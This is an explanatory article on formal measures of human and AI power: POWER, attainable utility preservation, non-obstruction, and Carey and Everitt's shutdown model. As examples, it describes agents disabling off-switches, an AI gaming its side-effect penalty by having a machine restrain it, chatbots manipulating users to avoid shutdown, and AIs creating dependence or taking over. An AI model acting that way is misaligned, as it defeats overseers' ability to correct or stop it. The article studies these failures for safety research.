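# Measuring and protecting human power with average optimal value and related formal measures

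## How average optimal value measures power

Average optimal value is a mathematical measure of power, meaning the ability to achieve things. It considers a range of goals that an agent (a person, a robot or a program) might have, and averages how well the agent could do at each by acting as well as possible from its present situation. A high average means the agent could get much of what it wanted, almost regardless of what that was. Alexander Turner developed the measure as a doctoral student at Oregon State University, in work on the danger that AI systems will take power from people. Calculating it for a person whom an AI serves can show whether the AI's actions raise or lower that person's average.

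The mathematics draws on the dispositional view in philosophy, which holds that power is an ability someone can have without using it. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adopts this view and treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In this view, money is power because it helps with many different goals, and a person under physical restraint has little power because most goals become harder to pursue. Power also depends on a person's surroundings. Turner's explanatory post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, points out that banknotes would be of little use to someone living alone near Alpha Centauri.

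Turner built the measure to study why so many different goals favour keeping options open. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) presented a formal theory of that tendency. He said on the podcast AXRP that he also wanted to know why an AI that preserves its own ability to pursue randomly generated goals tends to avoid damage that nobody had told it to avoid. In May 2023 he added a warning to the top of the post. He still thought its narrow technical claims were correct, but he called the post "practically irrelevant to alignment" (the problem of making AI systems act in line with human purposes) because it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do when developers train an AI. That objection weakens predictions about trained systems, but it matters much less for the measure itself, which uses reward functions only to write goals down.

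### States, policies and value

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of someone making a series of choices. For example, a traveller at a railway junction might choose between a line to the coast and another to the mountains.

A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. For the traveller, it is her location; in the video game Pac-Man, it is everything on the screen. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as boarding the coast train. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. For example, the coast train might reach the coast nine times in ten and otherwise end up in the mountains. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action, not on how the traveller reached the junction. Turner's definitions also assume finitely many states and actions.

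A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each state, for example taking the coast train at the junction and staying once at the coast. A *reward function* represents a goal by assigning a number to each state. Someone who loves the sea might have a reward function that gives the coast 0.9, the mountains 0.4 and the junction 0.2. A hiker's would swap the first two numbers. The railway is the same for both. The measure relies on this separation between what is possible and what is desirable to hold the railway fixed and vary the goals.

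Rewards arrive over time, so the model needs a rule for adding them up. *Discounting* multiplies a reward that lies t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 1/2, a reward one step away counts half as much as a reward now, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. An agent with γ near 0 cares about almost nothing beyond the next step, while one with γ near 1 is patient. A reward r that arrives at every step from now on, for ever, has the discounted total

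r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ).

The value of a policy from a given state is the expected discounted total of rewards for an agent that starts there and follows the policy. The *optimal value*, written V*_R(s, γ), is the highest value that any policy achieves from state s for the reward function R. Suppose the trains are reliable, nobody can remain at the junction, and anyone who reaches the coast or the mountains stays there. If γ is 1/2, the sea-lover's best policy is to take the coast train, and her optimal value at the junction is 0.2 + 0.9 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1.1. The hiker's best policy is to take the mountain train, which also gives an optimal value of 1.1.

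### From the plain average to POWER

Let D be the goal distribution: the reward functions under consideration, with the weight given to each. The average optimal value of a state s is then

average of V*_R(s, γ) over all R in D.

One must find the best policy for each goal separately before averaging. The sea-lover takes one train and the hiker takes the other, and both good results go into the average.

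Turner's thesis identifies two defects in this plain average. The first is that it includes the reward for the state where the agent already is, over which the agent has no control. Imagine two junctions with identical onward trains, where one is a pleasant place on nearly every goal in the distribution and the other is dismal. The pleasant junction would have the higher average optimal value, although a traveller there can do nothing that a traveller at the dismal one cannot. (If every state's reward follows the same distribution, the first reward adds the same amount everywhere and does no harm to comparisons.)

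The other defect is scale. The sea-lover's optimal value rises from 1.1 at γ = 1/2 to 8.3 at γ = 0.9 and 89.3 at γ = 0.99, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Her options stay the same, and the sum grows only because more of the future counts towards it. The plain average therefore gives no usable answer for a very patient agent.

POWER, which Turner writes in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word, removes both defects:

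POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over D of [V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes only the unearned first reward. If the agent can stay where it is and chooses to, the later rewards for staying still count, as they should, because staying was a choice. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1, so POWER is an average reward per step. For the sea-lover at γ = 0.9, the corrected figure is (8.3 − 0.2) × 0.1/0.9 = 0.9, the reward of the place where she ends up. It is also 0.9 at the other two discount rates.

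Turner proves that POWER changes continuously with the discount rate γ from 0 to 1, so it can be defined even for a perfectly patient agent. POWER cannot exceed the average, over goals, of the highest reward available anywhere in the environment, and an agent reaches this ceiling if it can get to any state in one step and remain there. If an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99. For a patient agent, then, a change it can reverse in one step has little effect on POWER, and larger differences come mostly from lasting gains and losses.

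### An agent with k lasting options

Suppose now that k lines leave the junction, each to a different town, and that whoever arrives in a town stays for good, so the towns are lasting outcomes. Suppose also that the goal distribution draws each town's payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. What is the traveller's POWER?

For any one goal, let M be the payoff of the best town. The best policy is to go there directly, which gives

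V*_R(s, γ) = R(s) + γM + γ²M + … = R(s) + γM/(1 − γ).

Subtracting R(s) from the optimal value and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves M, the largest of k independent uniform numbers. M does not depend on the discount rate, and POWER is its expected value.

To find that average, note that M is below some level x only if all k payoffs are below x. Each of them is below x with probability x, so all of them are with probability x^k, and M exceeds x with probability 1 − x^k. For a quantity that lies between 0 and 1, adding up the probability of exceeding x over all x from 0 to 1 gives the average:

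POWER = ∫₀¹ (1 − x^k) dx = 1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1).

The same result follows without an integral. If k points fall at random on a line of length 1, they cut it into k + 1 pieces, each with an average length of 1/(k + 1). The highest point has k of those pieces below it, so its average position is k/(k + 1).

| Options (k) | POWER | Cost of losing one option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 = 0.500 | – |
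| 2 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |
| 3 | 3/4 = 0.750 | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 |
| 4 | 4/5 = 0.800 | 1/20 = 0.050 |
| 10 | 10/11 ≈ 0.909 | 1/110 ≈ 0.009 |
| 100 | 100/101 ≈ 0.990 | 1/10,100 ≈ 0.0001 |

Going from k options to k − 1 lowers the measure by k/(k + 1) − (k − 1)/k, which simplifies to 1/(k(k + 1)). Losing an option therefore lowers it more when few remain. If one of three lines closes, the traveller loses 1/12, and if another closes after it, she loses 1/6. An agent that falls from a hundred options to fifty loses only about 0.01, roughly what an agent with ten options loses when one disappears, because the best of fifty independent payoffs is nearly always close to 1 already. Other assumptions about the payoffs would give a different curve, and POWER is in general sensitive to the goal distribution.

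In the first row of the table, an agent with one option has no choice but still scores 1/2. Its only available future has high value under some goals and low value under others, and these values average to 1/2. A score of 1/2 therefore represents no choice in this example, and further options can add at most another 1/2.

Counting options is simple here only because every town is one step away and permanent. Turner's thesis compares three states that show what happens in other cases, again with uniform payoffs. From a dead end, POWER is 1/2. From a state where the agent can either stay or move to a neighbouring state and stay there, it is 2/3, as for two towns. In the third case, the agent must return immediately from the neighbouring state, so it can be there only every other step, and POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This is close to 2/3 for an impatient agent but falls to 7/12 for a perfectly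 patient one. The agent can reach two states in both the second and third cases, but it has less POWER in the third because it cannot stay in the neighbouring state.

An agent's POWER also depends on how much it discounts future reward. In an example from *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an agent can eat candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and hugging a friend. Each of the three outcomes is permanent. An agent that cares only about the next step compares candy with waiting and has a POWER of 2/3. A perfectly patient agent compares all three outcomes and has a POWER of 3/4. For a discount rate γ in between, POWER is 2/3 + γ²/12. The same post describes two roommates who agree that one will pick tonight's ice cream shop and the other will decide where they live next year. The first has more power in the short term and the second has more in the long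 term, so any comparison of their power needs to specify a time horizon.

### What the number means

POWER describes what an agent could achieve for many goals, regardless of the goal it actually has. Suppose the traveller starts with three lines and wants only to live by the sea. Closing the mountain line takes away nothing she cares about, but her POWER still falls from 3/4 to 2/3. An agent can also have high POWER and achieve little, because it uses its options badly or not at all.

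Average optimal value measures how well the traveller can do when she chooses after learning her goal. If she had to buy her ticket before learning it, every town would offer an expected payoff of 1/2, however many towns there were. The excess over 1/2 in the table therefore comes from matching her choice to her goal. This seems to fit the everyday idea that power means being able to get one's way, as distinct from being well treated.

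POWER is also an average, so a state with more of it is not necessarily better for most goals. On AXRP, Turner gave the example of someone who can teleport to every place on Earth except one, and who could take an extra step to upgrade the device so that it reaches the last place too. The upgrade would raise this person's power slightly, but for nearly every destination it is better to go there immediately. His thesis includes a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, yet the second action is best for two thirds of goals.

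The word "optimal" needs the most care, because an agent may have almost no chance of finding its optimal policy. There is a policy under which any given person buys the winning lottery ticket, but Turner concedes that it seems wrong to say that people therefore have the power to win the lottery. He illustrates this with a model in which an agent has an astronomical number of actions, and two of its five final outcomes can each be reached by only one action. A perfectly patient agent has a POWER of 5/6, which counts all five outcomes. An agent that had to learn by trial and error would almost certainly never find the two hard-to-reach outcomes, and the other three give a POWER of 3/4.

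## Measuring a person's options instead of the AI's

Turner first used attainable utility to limit an AI's side effects. His method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises an AI for changing its own ability to achieve a set of goals. Much of the method can also be used to measure human power, but some design choices that work for measuring an AI's options give the wrong answer for the people around it.

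### How attainable utility preservation works

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from a common failure in which designers give an AI the wrong reward function and notice only afterwards. They can correct the function, but that is too late if a factory robot has already broken an expensive machine. Breaking the machine makes many goals harder to achieve, because the factory could have used it to make many products. Turner explains in his thesis the hope that an AI that stays able to pursue random goals also stays able to pursue the correct one.

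The designer supplies a primary reward function R for the task and a set of auxiliary reward functions, numbered i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The AI can also take an action ∅, which means doing nothing. For each auxiliary goal, Q_i(s, a) is the AI's attainable utility if it takes action a in state s and pursues goal i as well as possible from then on. To score an action, the AI

1. calculates Q_i(s, a) for every auxiliary goal,
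2. calculates Q_i(s, ∅), its attainable utility for the same goals after doing nothing,
3. adds up the sizes of the differences, ignoring their signs,
4. divides by the total of the Q_i(s, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary rewards do not matter, and
5. multiplies the result by a number λ and subtracts it from the task reward.

As a formula:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

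Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, and its attainable utilities after doing nothing are 4 and 6. Pushing a crate into a corner would change them to 1 and 7. The differences, 3 and 1, add up to 4, and dividing by the do-nothing total of 10 gives 0.4. Multiplying by λ, which is 0.67 by default in the experiments, gives a penalty of about 0.27, which is subtracted from the robot's reward for the push.

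A larger λ makes the AI more cautious, but if λ is too large, the AI stops being useful. In the experiments, completing the task earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, after which the AI could achieve no auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore λ, so an AI with λ above 1 never finished.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid environments, each with one side effect to avoid. They drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random for each trial, and found that even five produced cautious behaviour. These were toy problems, and the planning versions of AUP had a perfect model of the environment. The experiments are useful here because comparing the versions shows what each design choice does.

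| Version | Comparison | Changes penalised | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Doing nothing from this step | Gains and losses | None |
| Starting state | The situation at the start | Gains and losses | Off-switch, pallet |
| Inaction | The AI never having acted | Gains and losses | Vase |
| Decrease | Doing nothing from this step | Losses only | Off-switch |

A starting-state baseline penalizes an AI for every change since the beginning, including changes the AI did not cause. In the pallet test, the AI blocked a pallet that was already on its way to a person. The inaction baseline does not penalize changes that would have happened anyway, but it creates a different problem. In the vase test, the AI earned its reward by saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the AI had never acted, so an intact vase counted as a continuing change, and the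 AI put it back on the belt to break. Full AUP avoids this by using the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which makes a new comparison at every step.

The off-switch test shows why AUP penalises gains as well as losses. An AI about to be shut down can achieve almost nothing, so disabling its off-switch raises its attainable utility for nearly every goal. A penalty on losses alone would give it no reason to leave the switch working.

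The number of steps compared also matters. A simpler version of AUP compared outcomes only one step ahead and disabled the switch, even though it penalised gains. Its calculation assumed that an AI that did nothing now could still disable the switch at the next step, so the penalty for disabling it now was small. In an example where the only auxiliary goal is staying on, the penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the experiments' discount rate of 0.996. Full AUP avoids this error by modelling several steps of doing nothing.

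### What changes when the subject is a person

AUP protects people only indirectly, because an AI's options and a person's options can change independently. If an AI locks a door and knows the code, its own options hardly change, but the person inside loses most of theirs. A capable AI might also exploit this. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who discussed the method with Turner, pointed out that an AI could build a powerful machine and have it restrain the AI. The AI's measured abilities would then stay close to what they would have been had it done nothing, so the penalty would stay small while people lost control.

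One can measure the person's attainable utility directly, but this changes the calculation in several ways.

The AI's policy becomes part of the person's environment because it helps determine what follows from each of the person's actions, so the same person with the same skills can have more power beside one AI than beside another. The measure holds the AI's policy fixed and varies only the person's goals and actions.

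The calculation also needs a model of human behaviour. AUP can use the AI's best policy for each auxiliary goal because the AI computes or learns those policies. A person may not find the best way to achieve a goal, so the measure has to use what that person would actually do.

Gains in a person's options are welcome, because a person usually turns an AI on to be able to do more. AUP penalises gains in the AI's own options because an AI that becomes more capable may also become harder to correct. Losses in the person's options still count against the AI, and a designer has to decide whether gains for some goals can make up for losses for others.

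The measure also needs a new baseline, because "doing nothing" describes one action by the AI. A person without the AI would still pursue their plans by other means, so anyone making the comparison has to specify those means.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) falls between the two approaches. It proposes an AI that weighs five objectives in order of priority, the fourth of which is a version of AUP for an AI that cannot observe everything. This version compares the auxiliary reward the AI expects after acting with what it expects after one step of inaction, and penalises changes in either direction. One possible auxiliary reward is 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it does not. With this reward, the AI is penalised for changing an option that belongs to people, but the method does not measure what else they can do.

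### Turner's non-obstruction condition

In 2020, Turner applied attainable utility to people with a condition he called non-obstruction. He was trying to explain why people might want a *corrigible* AI, meaning one that lets them correct it or shut it down and does not manipulate them. He argued that people want to remain able to get what they want, even if the AI's designers are wrong about what that is.

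Let S be a set of goals, each written as a payoff function that scores final outcomes. For a goal P in S, let V_P(on) be the person's attainable utility for P if they turn the AI on and then do what they would do if P were their goal. Let V_P(off) be the same quantity if they leave it off. The AI is non-obstructive with respect to S if

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every goal P in S.

So turning the AI on must not make the person less able to achieve any goal in the set. Turner adds a small tolerance, ε, so that trivial losses don't count as violations, and a time limit such as a year. He also leaves out goals like "nobody ever turns on an AI", which every AI would obstruct. A calculator passes easily for ordinary goals such as painting cars green or eating cake.

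Turner pictures the condition as a graph of the person's attainable utility for each possible goal. One line shows what the person could achieve with the AI off. In his drawings this line is nearly flat, because people can make some progress towards most things they try. A second line shows what the person could achieve with the AI on. For an AI that only maximises the number of paperclips, the second line spikes at paperclips and is near zero almost everywhere else. For an AI that gives people resources and leaves the decisions to them, the second line is above the first for every goal. Another of his examples is an AI that is especially good at painting things blue and refuses to assist torture. Its line peaks at blue paint, dips at torture, and is otherwise at least as high as the line for the AI being off.

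Non-obstruction means the "on" line never falls below the "off" line for goals in S. The change in average power is the area where the "on" line is higher minus the area where it is lower, with each goal weighted by the goal distribution.

An AI can satisfy the condition for opposite goals without knowing which one the person has. Turner's example is an AI that gives someone a large sum of money and shuts itself off. The money helps whether the person wants some quantity to rise or fall, because the person decides how to spend it.

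### Donuts, dogs and pancakes

Turner illustrates the condition with a small game in which a person decides whether to turn on an AI. If they leave it off, they choose between two outcomes, donuts and dogs. If they turn it on, the AI chooses among those two and pancakes, an outcome the person cannot reach alone.

Suppose the payoffs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, as for the railway towns, and the person always chooses their favorite outcome. With the AI off, they have two options, so their average payoff is 2/3.

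If the AI is on and always brings pancakes, the person receives the pancake payoff whatever they want, and the average falls to 1/2. The person gains under the third of goals that rank pancakes first, but would have done better with donuts or dogs under the other two thirds. If the AI always brings donuts, the average is also 1/2, but the person loses under the half of goals that rank dogs above donuts and gains under none. An AI that fixes the outcome in this game always obstructs some goal, because some people would have chosen a different outcome.

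A different AI might make pancakes available and let the person choose among all three. The average rises to 3/4. No goal does worse, since donuts and dogs are still available, and the third of goals that rank pancakes first do better. This AI also has a single policy that does not depend on the person's goal, but the outcome still depends on the goal because the person's choice does.

Now suppose the AI removes dogs but adds two new outcomes, pancakes and waffles, and lets the person choose. The person has three options instead of two, so the average rises from 2/3 to 3/4, as it did for the AI that removed nothing. But a person who wanted dogs most can no longer have them.

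| Situation | Average | Goals worse off | Goals better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI off: donuts or dogs | 2/3 | – | – |
| AI brings pancakes | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| AI brings donuts | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Person chooses donuts, dogs or pancakes | 3/4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Person chooses donuts, pancakes or waffles | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The loss is sizable for the people who suffer it. If dogs are the best of four outcomes, their average payoff is 4/5 and the runner-up's is 3/5, so a person who likes dogs best loses 1/5 on average. People whose goals put pancakes or waffles first, who make up half the distribution, gain 4/15 on average. Over the whole distribution, the gains come to 1/2 × 4/15 = 2/15 and the losses to 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/20. The difference, 1/12, is the rise from 2/3 to 3/4.

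Whether this is a good trade depends on what the person knows about their future goals. Someone who did not know what they would want could reasonably accept it as a bet in their favour, but someone who already knew that they wanted dogs would refuse. The average measures how good the trade is for the first person, and it counts the dog-lover's interests only in proportion to the weight that the goal distribution gives them.

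Non-obstruction does imply that average power does not fall. If w(P) is the weight on goal P, then

average with the AI on − average with the AI off = Σ w(P) × [V_P(on) − V_P(off)].

Non-obstruction makes every bracket zero or positive, and weights are never negative, so the sum cannot be negative for any weights that fall only on goals in S. With a tolerance of ε, the average can fall by at most ε. The removal of dogs shows that the converse fails. Inferring non-obstruction from averages would require checking that the average did not fall under any weighting of the goals, including those that put all the weight on a single goal.

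### Turner's claim about a benevolent dictator

The game also gives some support to Turner's claim that a dictator AI aligned with initial human values obstructs most goals. Such an AI takes over and pursues whatever people valued at the start. It may serve those values very well, but the same people could no longer steer towards a different future if they had, or came to have, other goals.

In a larger version of the game, suppose a person can choose among ten outcomes when the AI is off, but the AI always brings about the same one when it is on. The AI matches the person's own choice for the tenth of goals that rank this outcome first and obstructs the other nine tenths. With k outcomes, it obstructs 1 − 1/k of goals, so the claim becomes stronger when the person starts with more options.

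The game does not prove the claim for the real world, where a very capable AI dictator might also cure diseases or make everybody rich. People could then be better able than before to achieve even some goals that the AI does not pursue. "Most" also depends on which goals are in S, and on the dictator keeping the initial values instead of serving each new goal as it arises.

### What would happen with the AI off

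Every comparison so far assumes a known "off" line. That line is easy to draw in the game, but in the real world someone has to decide what people would do without the AI, and Turner's hard cases show how much depends on that decision.

In one case, an unfriendly AI built by somebody else will soon kill everyone unless the new AI prevents it. The baseline is what people could achieve with the new AI off, which is almost nothing for almost any goal. A new AI that killed everyone itself would therefore pass the test, because it would leave nobody worse off than the baseline. In another case, turning on a friendly AI sets off a nuclear bomb through a long chain of accidents. The AI counts as obstructive, although it neither intended nor could have foreseen the harm.

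Turner explains that non-obstruction describes what actually happens, not what the AI is trying to do. That seems a good answer to the case of the bomb, because a person who wants to know what they will lose by turning on an AI has reason to count accidents. It is a much weaker answer to the case of the doomed world, where the baseline is so low that the condition offers no protection.

A reader of the proposal raised the related objection that if an AI fails to start, people will probably restart it or turn on a similar one. The "off" situation then contains nearly the same AI as the "on" situation, so the two lines on the graph almost coincide. Turner replied that one should apply the baseline with some common sense and imagine that the designers pursue the goal by their own means for a limited time, such as a month, without turning on a similar AI. This also removes most rival catastrophes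 from the comparison.

However, a one-month time limit would miss any loss of control that takes a year to appear. Extending the limit to several years brings back the rival AIs and other disasters that it was meant to exclude. There may be no length that avoids both problems, so anyone who uses the condition should probably report results for several lengths.

The most developed objection concerned the shape of the "off" line. Turner draws it as fairly flat, but his critic expected tall peaks, because people without this particular AI would probably build other powerful systems and might aim them at too narrow a target. Suppose people with many different goals would all hastily build the same utopia, which matches one goal perfectly and serves the others badly. An AI that persuaded everyone to stop and think would help with all the other goals, but it would slightly lower attainable utility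 for the one goal the hasty plan matched, so it would violate strict non-obstruction.

The critic gave a smaller example with two goals, P and Q, that look the same to the people who hold them. Their present plan suits Q but does only 40% as well for P. The AI knows another plan that is 99% as good for Q and much better for P. People who do not yet know which goal is theirs would surely want to hear about it. But a strictly non-obstructive AI cannot tell them if doing so would lower attainable utility for Q at all, because the condition forbids any loss for any goal in S, however large the gain for other goals.

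Turner doubted that people's abilities without the AI would be so uneven, but agreed that strict non-obstruction would preserve any peaks. He suggested a margin, which the critic accepted for the likely cases. Under a 98% margin, the AI must keep attainable utility for each goal to at least 98% of its value with the AI off. This would permit the advice about P and Q, which lowers attainable utility for Q by only 1%. The critic could not say how to calculate the right margin for a given set of goals.

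A margin can also be used repeatedly. If each new version of an AI is judged against the situation that the previous version left, 35 successive losses of 2% would reduce a person's attainable utility to less than half its original value. Keeping the original situation as the baseline would prevent this, but estimating what people would have done without AI gets harder as the years pass. Turner conceded that a similar problem arises with several AIs at once, since each can pass the test alone while together they push the world in a bad direction.

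The critic also suggested comparing the AI with people who lack it but know everything it knows. An AI would then gain nothing by withholding information. He later doubted this remedy because it credits people with abilities they do not have, and an AI could pass the test by leaving people in a position that only much better-informed people could handle.

These problems would be more serious if Turner had proposed the inequality as a rule for an AI to follow. He said he had not, and compared it to Kepler's laws, which describe how planets move but not how to reach the moon. The condition can help people think about what they want from a corrigible AI even if its baseline is vague. But if an AI were to raise or protect it as a number, the baseline would need to be precise, because the AI's behaviour would depend on whichever version its designers wrote down.

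### A formal version with a shutdown button

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) avoids some of this vagueness by studying a simpler situation. An AI makes a first decision, which can affect what a person sees and believes. The person then decides whether to ask it to shut down. The AI makes a second decision, which helps determine whether it shuts down, and the person ends up with some utility. The running example is a chatbot that developers have trained to keep people talking. It might steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new window when the user does.

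In this model, a policy is non-obstructive if, for each goal on a list of possible goals, the person's expected utility is at least as high as it would be if the AI shut down. (The published definition uses a strict inequality, but its name, "weakly outperforms", and the later proof both require "at least as high".) The model also lets the person's behaviour vary with the goal, since a user who came to like the chatbot would probably stop asking it to shut down.

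The main result depends on two further definitions. An AI is *obedient* if it always shuts down when the person asks. The person is *vigilant* if they ask for shutdown whenever, given the information they have, it would be better for them than letting the AI continue. Vigilance depends partly on the AI, because an AI that deceives people or hides its plans can prevent them from seeing that they should stop it.

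Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change of goal and behaviour that leaves the person vigilant. An obedient policy that ensures vigilance is non-obstructive because the person asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse and the AI always complies, so the AI continues only when that is at least as good as stopping. To prove the converse, they take any policy that sometimes disobeys, or sometimes leaves the person unaware of the need to stop it, and construct a goal for which that failure is bad enough to make the policy worse than shutdown.

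The theorem partly confirms a conjecture by Michael Dennis, who suggested in reply to Turner that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive. It also requires that a change of goal not make the person less attentive, which is a demanding condition because real people do not watch their software all the time.

In the same model, an AI that correctly guesses what a person wants can still violate non-obstruction, because it can serve their present goal well and obstruct another goal they might have had. Carey and Everitt call an AI *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever that would be better for the person, whether or not they ask. They describe a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out from the resulting instruction what the user really values, and then does the opposite of what the user said. It shuts down whenever it should, so it is shutdown aligned. But if the user's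 goal changed and they simply wanted the chatbot to obey, their expected utility would be −1, compared with 0 if it had shut down.

Their results also show a weakness in using shutdown as a baseline. Shutdown in this model comes after the AI's first decision, so the baseline includes the effects of that decision. Suppose an AI takes over a town's water supply and dismantles the old pumps. Shutting it down would now be a disaster, so vigilant residents would never ask for it, and the AI would satisfy the formal condition even if it ran the supply badly. Turner's baseline, in which nobody turned the AI on, gives a different result because the old pumps would still be working. The two baselines resemble two of the AUP variants, one based on what would happen if the AI stopped now and the other on what would have happened if it had never acted. Stopping now was the better comparison for limiting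 an AI's side effects, but when used to measure a person's options, it can miss the dependence that the AI has created.

Carey and Everitt close the gap by also requiring *caution*. A cautious AI leaves the person at or above a neutral level of utility, set at zero, if it shuts down. They prove that obedience, vigilance and caution together guarantee that the person's expected utility is not negative. Nayebi shows why the extra conditions matter by proving, in a related shutdown game, that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent. An AI can respond properly to correction and still do harm on average, or resist correction and do good on average. His own design guarantees a benefit only if the overseer is vigilant and shutdown is safe.

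Caution and vigilance both depend on the person's true utility function. Without it, nobody can say when shutdown would be better or whether shutdown would leave the person above the neutral level. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that this limits the direct use of their definitions. If designers knew the true utility function, they could build an AI to maximise it, and the person's instructions would be far less useful.

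## Choosing which goals count

A designer who averages over many goals doesn't need to know a person's true utility function, but somebody still has to choose which goals to include and how much weight to give each one. This choice can reverse a result. Turner notes that if the goal distribution puts all its weight on one state, that state has the most POWER, even when it is a dead end. Suppose a traveller could either be stuck in town A for good or stand at a junction with trains to towns B and C. If the only goal considered is being in A, being stuck there scores 1 and standing at the junction scores 0.

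Turner and colleagues deal with this by comparing relabelled versions of the same distribution. The payoff could be at A, B or C, and the junction scores higher in two of these three cases, so it wins what they call a vote. They prove that a state cannot lose the vote if its options contain a relabelled copy of the other state's options. But every relabelling counts equally, and they acknowledge that some goals may be more likely than others in practice. This is a serious limitation when the subject is a person. Whatever the result of the vote, someone whose family lives in A loses a great deal if an AI moves her to the junction.

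### One menu under three rules

Designers who treat all outcomes alike still have to choose a scoring rule. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and a person can guarantee any one of k of them.

If payoffs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the person's average is k/(k + 1), as for the railway towns. If exactly one of the three outcomes matters, and each is equally likely to be the one, the person succeeds with probability k/3, the chance that this outcome is on the menu. A third measure is the base-2 logarithm of the number of options, which is the number of yes-or-no choices (bits) needed to pick one.

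| Options (k) | Random payoffs, k/(k + 1) | One outcome matters, k/3 | Counting in bits, log₂ k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.58 |

All three rules give a higher score to having more options, but they differ in how much each extra option adds. An AI might have to choose between giving someone two options for certain and taking a gamble that leaves them with one or three, each with probability 1/2. With random payoffs, the gamble averages 0.625, below the 0.67 for two certain options. In bits, it averages 0.79, below the 1 for two certain options. If one outcome matters, both choices score 0.67.

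The disagreement grows with the number of options. Going from 50 options to 100 adds one bit, the same as going from one option to two. With random payoffs, it adds about 0.01, and if exactly one of a hundred outcomes matters, it raises the chance of success from 1/2 to 1. So a designer who picks a rule is also deciding whether an AI should work hardest for people with few options or keep adding options for people who already have many.

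The middle rule is also odd in that it depends on outcomes the person cannot reach. Someone who can reach two of three outcomes scores 2/3. If the designer adds a fourth, unreachable outcome to the model, the score falls to 1/2, even though the person can still reach the same two.

### Flexibility, freedom and capability

Economists were working on the value of menus decades before anyone applied the idea to AI. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. Someone who does not know whether she will want fish or meat tonight may prefer a restaurant that serves both to one that serves only fish and to one that serves only meat. Kreps assumed that a menu is at least as good as any part of it, and allowed two menus together to be better than either alone. With one further consistency condition, such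 a person chooses as if she had a list of possible future tastes and valued a menu A at

value of A = Σ over tastes s of [ max over items a in A of u(a, s) ],

where u(a, s) is the payoff of item a under taste s. For each taste she finds the best item, and then she adds up the results. Average optimal value does the same for a choice that takes one step, with goals in place of tastes. The difference is where the tastes come from. Kreps infers them from the person's own choices between menus, whereas Turner's designer supplies them.

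Choices between menus do not reveal enough to infer a person's goals, though inferring them sounds preferable for a measure of human power. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, explains that representations of this kind cannot separate the strength of a person's tastes from her beliefs about how likely they are. If she has a 1/2 chance of craving fish and would then get a payoff of 4 from it, fish adds 2 to the value of the menu. A 1/4 chance and a payoff of 8 also add 2. She would choose the same restaurants in both cases, so we cannot tell from her choices how much weight to give the craving.

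Richer data help identify people's possible future tastes. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended Kreps's analysis to a larger set of menus and proved that the set of possible future tastes is then essentially unique. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, also identified the probabilities of those tastes by combining choices between menus with records of what people later pick from them. Their theory also covers people who overlook some of the tastes they will turn out to have. A measure of power that relies on what people ask for in advance could therefore miss options they will later want, since nobody asks an AI to protect an option they do not expect to want.

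Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, took the opposite approach and ranked menus without using tastes at all. They proposed three axioms:

1. All menus with a single item offer the same freedom, because they offer no choice.
2. A menu of two items offers more freedom than either item alone.
3. Adding the same new item to two menus does not change which offers more freedom.

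Together these axioms imply that only the number of items matters. To see why, take four items, a, b, c and d. The first axiom ranks {a} and {c} equally, and adding b to both leaves {a, b} equal to {b, c}. Likewise, it ranks {b} and {d} equally, and adding c to both leaves {b, c} equal to {c, d}. So {a, b} and {c, d} rank equally, and the same steps work for menus of any size. The second axiom then ranks larger menus above smaller ones.

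This result shows that a designer who counts options accepts that an item nobody would ever choose adds as much freedom as any other. In Kreps's sum, such an item adds nothing because it is not the best item under any taste. Foster's survey of freedom measures, *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing*, covers both approaches, as well as measures that value a menu by its best item under a single preference.

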